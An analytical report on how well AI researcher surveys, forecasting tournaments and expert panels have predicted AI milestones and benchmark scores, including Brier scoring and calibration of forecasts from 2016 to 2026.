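Quicksort is odd in a different way, because Levermore had already counted it as met by February 2023. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, whether or not AI could already do it. Respondents could have answered zero years, and Alexander reports that a few did so in 2022. But averaging many future dates always gives a future date. "2028 or earlier" therefore shows when respondents expected the task to be feasible, and isn't evidence that AI still couldn't write quicksort in October 2023.

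### Round numbers and small groups

The median dates for mathematics changed more than any others in the table. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier and the median for the Putnam moved 24 years earlier.

The direction of these jumps is probably real, but their size is doubtful. Thirty-one people considered theorems in 2016, and about half of them would have received the fixed-probabilities form, so the date of 2066 seems to rest on around 15 answers. A different 15 researchers from the same conferences could easily have given a median of 30 or 40 years.

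People also like round numbers. In Alexander's list for 2022, 16 of the 32 tasks have a median date of 2027, five years after the survey. They include the Putnam, folding laundry, assembling Lego sets and winning at poker. Researchers probably didn't think all these tasks equally difficult. Many people likely write "five years" when a task seems hard but within reach, so the medians don't show which of these tasks researchers thought harder.

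The averaged curves are less affected by this because they also use the 10% and 90% answers. In the 2023 chart, the Putnam comes after both laundry and Lego, and poker is among the earliest milestones. For theorems, the averaged curves moved 14 years between 2016 and 2023, about half the 29-year jump in the medians. The two comparisons end in different years, but the 14-year shift is better evidence of how far opinion moved, since it uses all the answers and the larger 2023 sample.

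### How the form of the question changes the date

People give later dates when a survey asks for probabilities by fixed years than when it asks for the years matching fixed probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, while for those who gave probabilities it was 34 years away. The organisers assigned respondents at random, and each group had more than 800 people, so a difference in who was asked can't explain the gap.

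All three surveys in the series show the same pattern. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the organisers had already seen it when they tested the questions on paid online workers, so it isn't unique to AI researchers.

The gap between forecasts given as years and forecasts given as probabilities seems to grow the further away the event is expected to be. The 2016 survey also asked when machines could take over particular jobs. The two groups agreed about truck drivers, with those who named years giving a median of ten years for an even chance and those who gave probabilities putting the chance within ten years at 50%. For AI researchers, the first group expected an even chance within 50 years, but the second put the chance within 50 years at only 10%.

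One possible reason is that a low percentage feels like a cautious answer about anything remote, and so does "50" or "100" years. A person can give both answers without noticing that they conflict. Alexander suggests that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot, which would make their answers sensitive to small changes in wording. Many worked on particular problems such as computer vision or robot arms, and may never have thought about these questions before.

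For the fixed-years group, the 50% date can depend on the choice of a gamma curve. In 2016 the group's median answers for HLMI were 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. (The last period should have been 50 years, but a typing error made it 40, and later surveys kept it for consistency.) None of these answers reaches 50%, so for a person who answered like this, the 50% date comes from extending the fitted curve beyond their answers, and a curve of another shape would give another date. The same must be true of many fixed-years answers on research mathematics.

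For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023, combining answers to the two forms of the question produced a 50% date 24 years away. This is a sensible compromise, but neither group gave that number. For tasks that seemed far off, such as proving theorems and solving open problems, the published date is probably best read as the middle of a range at least a decade wide. The form of the question matters much less for quicksort or Angry Birds.

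### How the dates moved between surveys

For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the averaged 50% dates moved earlier by a mean of 1.0 year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, in what they call an eventful year for AI.

The 2023 respondents named dates one year earlier than the 2022 group did. They also answered more than a year later, so the remaining wait would have shrunk by that much even if the dates had stayed the same. Together, these changes shortened the wait by about two years, a considerable revision for tasks that people expected within five or ten years.

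Grace and colleagues tested the change in forecasts for each task separately, using only the fixed-probabilities answers and trimming the extremes. The change was statistically significant for only seven of the 32 tasks, all towards a shorter wait. Quicksort, Angry Birds, the Putnam and theorems were not among the seven. For theorems, the estimated change was close to zero, with a margin of error of more than seven years in each direction.

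Between 2016 and 2023, however, the forecast dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, and earlier for only three. The first survey covered 32 tasks, but its main chart shows 18, so the comparison presumably used those. If so, the three exceptions must be proving publishable theorems, the Putnam and writing a bestselling novel. Respondents in 2016 expected all three around the middle of the century, and those in 2023 expected them clearly earlier.

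For four of the other 15 tasks (Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft and folding laundry), the date forecast in 2016 had already passed when the 2023 survey went out. That survey asked only about the future, so its dates for these tasks had to be later, whatever researchers thought of progress. Several others had 2016 forecasts of 2024 or 2025, which left almost no room for an earlier date. The results for the 15 tasks therefore don't show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

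Alexander offers another explanation, based on an old joke that fusion power is always 30 years away. If people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard task, they will give about the same number whenever they are asked, and the predicted date will keep moving later. If they have a date in mind, it will stay the same unless they learn something new. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022, the median date for a typical task moved three years later, halfway between the two patterns.

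In the 2016 survey, researchers' median forecast was that AI would win at Angry Birds in four years. By 2022 the median had fallen to two years, although the predicted date had moved back from 2020 to 2024. Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected AI to achieve soonest in both surveys.

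## How accurate the survey predictions were

By early 2023, AI had done about as many of the surveys' tasks as researchers had predicted in 2016, though often not the ones they had thought most likely. The researchers who answered the same questions in 2022 were much less accurate, and gave future dates for tasks that AI had already done. The largest known error in the 2016 forecasts was in mathematics, where AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years before the date by which researchers had given it a 50% chance of doing so.

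### The first scoring, in 2023

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared the median answers for all 32 tasks with what AI had publicly done by February 2023. Levermore used only the fixed-probabilities answers because none of the periods in the fixed-years form had ended. Allowing one year for public demonstration, he evaluated each forecast at 5.5 years after the survey instead of 6.5.

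He judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. The researchers' answers implied about 9, so their prediction of the overall pace was very close to his estimate.

Calculating a Brier score requires one probability per task, which Levermore got by rounding down. For example, researchers gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within three years and a 50% chance within ten, so he used 10% as their forecast for 5.5 years. The table below is this report's own recalculation from his judgements.

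| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Done | Not done | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21, the score in Levermore's revised version. Most of the error comes from six tasks that were counted as 10% likely but that AI achieved. These were writing Python code, transcribing speech, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining a game program's moves, and showing a filmed scene from a new angle.

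His first version gave a score of 0.19. After readers objected, he changed StarCraft from done to not done, and explaining a program's moves from not done to done, so the number of tasks done stayed at ten. Only the second change affected the score, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the task is done. The forecast for explaining moves counted as 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average over 32 tasks by 0.025.

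A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. But someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would happen could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The researchers' views on which tasks were easier therefore barely improved their score.

### Shifting and shuffling the dates

Levermore tested whether the researchers had been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall by shifting all their forecasts by the same factor and scoring the results. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. The real forecasts did best, which Levermore took as a slight reason to distrust forecasts more than 1.5 times earlier or later than the researchers' own.

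The real advantage may be smaller. Applying the rounding rule he describes to his table gives 0.24 and 0.25 for the two larger shifts.

The test also can't detect errors in the most distant forecasts, so it supports the researchers' dates only for tasks they expected fairly soon. Researchers gave the Putnam milestone a 10% chance of being reached within 15 years. Dividing that by 1.5 gives ten years, which is still well beyond the 5.5-year cut-off, so the forecast gets the same score either way. The same is true of the forecasts for publishable theorems and bestselling novels.

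Levermore also tested whether the researchers had predicted the order of the tasks well. He randomly reassigned the same forecasts among the tasks, so that the forecast for poker might go to folding laundry. The score worsened to 0.31, which he read as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would progress fastest.

But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the result was worse than a typical shuffle. Across all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts, the average score is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. The researchers probably knew something about the order, but 32 tasks are too few to be confident of it.

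### The same questions in 2022

Alexander scored both the 2016 and the 2022 answers in June 2023. By his count, the 2016 respondents had predicted dates that were too early for six tasks and too late for six. The outcome fell outside the range they were confident about only once, when AI was not yet winning at Angry Birds although they had been 90% sure it would be by then.

This count is a rough test of bias because it was made before many of the forecast dates. In 2023, a task forecast for 2026 could count as early if AI had already done it, but it couldn't yet count as late.

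The 2022 respondents' median date was too late for all nine tasks that Alexander counted as done. For eight of them, they had given AI less than a 10% chance of succeeding so soon. The order in which they expected the tasks to be done was hardly related to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship).

The respondents predicted future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. They predicted 2025 for writing quicksort code and for sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups, but Alexander dates both to 2021.

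### Did respondents misread the question?

A survey that asks when AI will do something it has already done is confusing. A researcher who knew about Pluribus might have assumed the question meant something harder. If so, the dates given for tasks AI had already done would be weak evidence of how well researchers can forecast.

To check whether the errors arose because respondents misread questions about finished tasks, Alexander looked at tasks that AI had not yet done when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and he and his fellow judges ruled that it met five more milestones. The respondents had expected these milestones to take five, four, five, ten and nine years, and such a misreading can't explain these errors.

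This is a good check, but it is closer to one surprise than to five, because a single product did all five tasks. The researchers may also not have known what the labs had. The five tasks were already feasible by the survey's definition in the summer of 2022, because a lab was only months from releasing a system that could do them, but most conference authors had no way to see that system.

Alexander's explanation, which is also the idea behind the fusion joke, is that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable. They answer "six years" to say that a problem is hard but good people are making progress on it. On this view, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because they put tasks of medium difficulty five to ten years away and many did take about that long. Six years later, researchers predicted similar waits for tasks that were months away or already finished.

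Expected waits stayed fairly similar from survey to survey for the nearer tasks but fell for the hardest ones. Alexander writes that respondents put hard-sounding tasks about 50 years away in both 2016 and 2022, but the longest median wait in his 2022 table is 15 years, for publishable theorems. The expected wait for the Putnam fell from 35 years to five.

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence didn't stay a constant number of years away either. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of it by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 one. If the distance had stayed constant, the date would have moved to 2067. *Forecasting AI Progress* found 2060 in its 2019 survey, with no significant change from 2016. A habit of giving comfortable round numbers is therefore a plausible explanation for forecasts of five or ten years, but not for the most distant ones.

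### How much depends on the judge

Levermore and Alexander discussed many of the tasks before Alexander published, so their scores are not independent. They eventually agreed on nearly every task, but could easily have scored several the other way.

The StarCraft milestone was hard to judge. AlphaStar had beaten nearly everyone but had not shown that it could beat the champions, which is why Levermore changed his mind about counting it. The case for counting it is that DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast the program could act. Without the limit it might have beaten anyone, and teaching it to read the screen looked like a modest extra step. Whether the milestone was met depends on whether "beat the best players" means beating them at human speed.

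The translation milestone sets a low standard, comparing AI with a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating. Levermore counted it as not done, partly because three bilingual friends thought they could translate web pages better than AI. Alexander first leaned towards counting it as done after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The friends' opinions and the quick tests are both weak evidence about a milestone that covers most types of text in most popular languages.

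Alexander at first judged speech transcription more strictly than Levermore, because AI did not match the best human transcribers. Levermore counted the milestone as met because it requires only a typical person's level, and OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper came close to professionals. Some doubt remained about whether AI could handle noisy rooms and varied accents, which the milestone also requires. Alexander dated the milestone to 2022 in his published table for the 2016 survey, but marked it as not done in his table for the 2022 survey. The two tables conflict in the same way on showing a filmed scene from a new angle.

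Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts and Levermore also disagreed about what counts as meeting the two sorting milestones, writing quicksort code and learning to sort lists much longer than those in training. Stein-Perlman argued that language models didn't meet them because the questions described a network working out the method from limited examples. Levermore took the limits to apply to what the system receives with the task, not to its training data. For the long lists, he relied on a different kind of program, which sorted up to a billion numbers over three times as fast as a standard method. But speed alone doesn't show that a system learned to sort without being given the form of the solution.

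These disagreements can change how accurate the researchers' forecasts appear. A judge who rejected both transcription and Python code would improve the researchers' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.16. A judge who accepted those two and also counted translation and the high school history essay would raise it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. (The 0.16 and 0.26 figures are original calculations.) Counting more of these tasks as achieved worsens the score because the researchers had considered each of the four unlikely so soon.

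Requiring a public demonstration affects Levermore's score less than one might expect. The tasks that labs were most likely to have been able to do but hadn't shown were probably Angry Birds, folding laundry and beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes of practice. He scored all three as 50% forecasts, which get 0.25 whether or not the task was achieved. This was lenient for Angry Birds, because the researchers had given it a 90% chance within six years and the cut-off came half a year before the six years were up.

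### The ten-year forecasts, scored in 2026

The 2016 respondents who got the fixed-years form estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Nobody seems to have published a score for these answers. The calculation below is original and uses the median probabilities from AI Impacts for six tasks that AI has clearly done.

| Task | Chance given within ten years | Squared error |
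|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 25% | (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 |
| Write simple Python code | 50% | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| Answer short factual questions better than an expert | 50% | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 70% | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 |

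The errors add up to 2.30 and average 0.38. The Putnam error is about two-fifths of the total. Levermore did not count the essay milestone as met in February 2023, but there is no reasonable doubt that it has been met now.

Angry Birds is harder to score because no public result shows a program beating the best players. A contest that might settle the question seems unlikely soon. IJCAI hosted earlier Angry Birds matches, but its 2026 programme, *Competitions*, doesn't include one. Researchers gave the task 90%, their highest figure for any task. Including it raises the average to about 0.45 if the task was not feasible by mid-2026, or lowers the average to 0.33 if it was, which seems more likely.

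All of these scores are worse than 0.25, but the choice of tasks is unfair to the researchers. Nearly all the tasks with clear outcomes are successes, because a task with no public result may still have been feasible. Scoring only successes penalises every low probability, including sensible ones.

Adding up the probabilities for all 32 tasks is a fairer test. The medians sum to 12.9, so the researchers expected about 13 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026. Levermore's ten, the essay and the Putnam bring the number of feasible tasks to 12. Translation and reading a text aloud like a voice actor are very probably feasible by now, and proving publishable theorems may be too. The real total is probably above 13, though nobody seems to have reassessed the whole list.

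The people who named years were more optimistic. Scoring their answers for the same six tasks with Levermore's rounding rule gives 0.26 instead of 0.38. This is slight evidence for asking people to name years, but any set of successes favours the more optimistic group. Each median also comes from few answers, probably about 22 for the Putnam.

### Which tasks came early and which came late

In 2023, Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Since then, AI has also progressed faster than expected in mathematics. The forecast for the Putnam was off by about 25 years, compared with a few years for quicksort.

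Respondents also misjudged how hard mathematics would be for machines compared with physical tasks. In 2016 they gave a two-legged robot a 30% chance of beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres within ten years, six times the chance they gave AI of matching the best Putnam entrants. They gave folding laundry a 55% chance within ten years and a 50% chance by about 2022, but Alexander listed it as not done in mid-2023.

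The game forecasts are harder to judge. AI reached the poker milestone on time. Researchers expected the StarCraft milestone by about 2022 and the Angry Birds one by 2019, but no public result clearly meets either. They may have misjudged what labs would bother to demonstrate rather than what AI could do.

Most of the 2016 respondents' forecasts that proved too late were wrong because the respondents did not foresee large language models. These models drove most of the progress in essays, question answering, code and contest mathematics, but GPT-2, one of the first well-known ones, came out three years after the survey. Because these errors share a cause, the record is a smaller test of the respondents' judgement than a list of 32 tasks suggests.

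## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Much of the argument over the surveys' accuracy is about whether AI has really done a task. Organisers of forecasting tournaments avoid most of this argument by asking for a number that people can look up later, such as the best score any AI system will have reached on a given benchmark by 30 June 2022. They state in advance which scores count, often ask for written reasons, and grade the forecasts afterwards. Some pay for accuracy or publish a ranking. Expert panels use similar questions but put them to selected people repeatedly. Most of the questions, however, are about test scores, which are only a rough guide to when AI will meet a milestone.

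Forecasters usually give a range as well as a best guess. For example, a forecaster might put the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a score at 30%, 40% and 55%. This means they see a one-in-four chance of a score below 30%, an even chance of a score below 40%, and a one-in-four chance of a score above 55%. Over many questions, results should land above a good forecaster's median about as often as below it, and 80% should land inside their 80% ranges. If results keep landing near the top of the range, the forecaster is expecting too little progress.

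| Exercise | When people forecast | Who took part | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest | August 2021, with later updates | 60 to 70 paid forecasters | Ten months to four years |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | June to October 2022 | 89 experts and 80 superforecasters | Two years or more |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Since June 2025 | 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public | Months to decades |
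| AI Digest surveys | Winter 2024–25 and January 2026 | 421 volunteers in the first survey | About one year |

### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of contest problems with free-form answers, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test image and video recognition.

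| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 52% in June 2025, but AI reached about that level three years early. The MATH and MMLU results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges.

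The forecasters had some excuses. Average winnings were only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. The record MATH score, by Google's model Minerva, also came out on the day of the deadline, and the 2022 forecast would have looked much better if the score had come out a day later.

But better-paid forecasters without the software limit were surprised too. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict AI's MATH score for 2026. The group gave about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3% by then, but AI reached that score in 2022.

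In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. AI then reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself and the Hypermind forecasters last, because the MMLU result was again far outside their range. This ranking is based on only two questions. Steinhardt was also judging a contest he had entered, but his forecasts were public beforehand and the results are numbers, so there was little room for favouritism.

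The Hypermind forecasters missed a second time despite having access to recent information. Their forecasts closed in mid-August 2022, a month after Steinhardt's and about six weeks after Minerva came out. Steinhardt had also publicly pointed out that their median for MMLU, 72.5%, looked too low, since combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could also check them against what happened. He had expected general improvements in language models to raise the MMLU score, and they did. For MATH, he had listed most of the sources of progress but had forgotten that later models would train on more data as well as being bigger.

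*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that machine learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is thin. Steinhardt judged his colleagues from hallway conversations in the first year and from formal forecasts with some money attached in the second. The apparent improvement may only reflect that researchers are more careful when they have to write down a number.

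### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this much larger tournament in 2022, with 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It wanted to find out whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether short-term accuracy helps show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in groups and revised them, and the organisers rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

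By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. Four of these were about AI: the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

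| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages are presumably the chance each group gave to a result at least as good, or as early, as the real one. A perfect forecaster should average about 50% on this measure, not 100%, because half of all results should come in above the forecaster's median and half below. The experts' percentages were therefore clearly too low, and the superforecasters' were far too low.

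If the four outcomes were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would get four figures as low as the superforecasters' only about once in 600 tries. But the outcomes are closely related, because progress in language models drove all four, so the forecasts are more like one or two large misses than four separate ones.

The superforecasters guessed too low partly because they didn't know the latest results. In the opening stage, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, and Steinhardt thinks they missed it but many of the AI experts had seen it. The superforecasters raised their forecasts a good deal later in the tournament but still ended up too low. One participant cited the first-year results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

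A few people had inside information. One, who took part in both exercises, later commented that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. When insiders abstain, a tournament is fairer but loses some of its best information.

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts made the larger errors, and they overestimated progress instead of underestimating it as they had on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the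 result was 0.01 million.

So experts in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and in AI the experts were closer to the truth. The AI experts may have understood their subject better. Or people who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and AI may be one of the rare technologies where the optimists did well. Four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

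Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant, but not accurate enough to beat the trend rule.

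### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most of the 2022 participants answered questions about AI only once, in a year when the field was about to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys its panel about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 16 minutes for the 2023 researcher survey.

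#### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

The panel's best-known mathematics question is whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the round closed on 15 September 2025 and included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

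OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than a year later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. It counts despite Alpöge's part in it, because this question requires only that AI assist.

Neither result has resolved the question yet, because its terms require the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise the solution. The institute's rules call for publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. For AI to count as having "substantially assisted", five specialists would have to agree that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

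In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how much the two-year rule affected his forecasts. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025, so he gave it a 2% chance. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The biggest influence on him was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland wondered whether this was hype but gave it some weight. The date turned out to be roughly right, although another company produced the solution.

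The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. That could still prove a good forecast because of how long recognition takes. The earliest possible date for it is late 2028, and in the only previous case, the Poincaré conjecture, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. A panellist who expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 could therefore reasonably have put 20% on the 2030 question.

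This defence doesn't work for the 2040 forecast, because any committee would have plenty of time by then. The median expert gave a 40% chance of "no", which must have mostly reflected doubt about the mathematics and now looks much too high. If the question resolves "yes", as it almost certainly will, the median forecast will have a squared error of 0.16. That is a moderate penalty for giving only a 60% chance within fifteen years to an event that was eleven months away.

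Superforecasters remained cautious even after Navier–Stokes, when they gave only a 10% chance to another Millennium solution before the end of 2026.

The panel's other mathematics forecast also seems too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach 75% on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026, a few months after the institute published these forecasts.

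#### Fifteen hard programming problems

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the hardest part of the contest programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute adds that the forecasting question can't now resolve below 33%, even if later problem sets are harder.

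A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. When the panel was answering, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no AI had solved before.

The exact percentage is only a rough guide, because each of the 15 problems is worth nearly seven percentage points. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, five correct answers are consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. But comparing one model with four models combined understates the improvement, since the best single model went from one problem to five. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% by the end of 2026, which is about two problems, or roughly one more than the best single model had solved earlier.

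A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least 60% by 2030. If the institute scores them separately in a few years, it can find out whether they also did better on other questions, which is the main advantage of returning to the same panel.

#### Time horizons in 2026

In spring 2026 the institute asked the panel to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI model can complete with 80% reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

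| Group | Best horizon by the end of 2026 | Year of an eight-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had already passed the public's year-end forecast, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that it had come close to the experts' forecast with more than seven months to go.

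These are medians, so progress would have had to almost stop for the experts' forecast to be about right. Other careful forecasters made a similar error that year. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes its writer's mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon, which looked clearly too conservative by early March.

Unlike in 2022, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, predicting that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner. They may have learned from their earlier misses. Or time horizons may be easier for generalists to predict, because METR publishes a long series of past values that a forecaster can extend without knowing much about AI.

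### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The most accurate benchmark forecasts came from the least selective of the four exercises. AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, advertised its survey on social media and in its newsletter, and 421 people answered at least some of the questions. They forecast what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

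| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 means performing as well as the starting code, and 1 means matching an expert's solution. Respondents therefore expected AI to go from well below the expert solutions to slightly above them within a year, and it did. The result is a little uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and some stronger models were untested. Several respondents forecast scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest average possible.

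Cybench was the largest miss, at 20 points. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later found that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. One likely reason is that some respondents started from o3's 71.7%, which didn't count under the survey's rules because it was the best of five attempts. Faulty problems may also have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this in its review because it believed that only 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and because different models had together solved 87%. But OpenAI's audit, published soon afterwards, implied a ceiling of roughly 84%, which would mean that no model could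 legitimately score the 88% that the median respondent forecast.

The respondents also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. About a third of them gave 80% ranges for the benchmarks. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected, although it may make the respondents look slightly better calibrated than they were because Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after writing its review.

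The benchmark forecasts were about right, but the same people did worse on other subjects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure.

### Why the AI Digest respondents did better

They only had to look a year ahead, which must have helped. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments with horizons of 6 to 24 months, partly so that forecasters quickly learn who is accurate. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy. Hypermind's forecasters missed the MATH result by almost 38 points when looking ten months ahead, and LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 proved wrong almost immediately.

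Recent data seems to have mattered more. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three weeks after the AI Digest survey opened, so the organisers could compare answers from before and after. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The overall median of 40% looks nearly perfect because it combines two groups with opposite errors. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the leaderboard had answered before o3 and 275 after it. If nearly everyone had answered in the first three weeks, the overall median would probably have been another bad underestimate.

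The later group's error was still much smaller, and some of it came from the data. OpenAI's own tests gave o3 a score of 24%, but the model's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%, and the final result was based on Epoch AI's tests.

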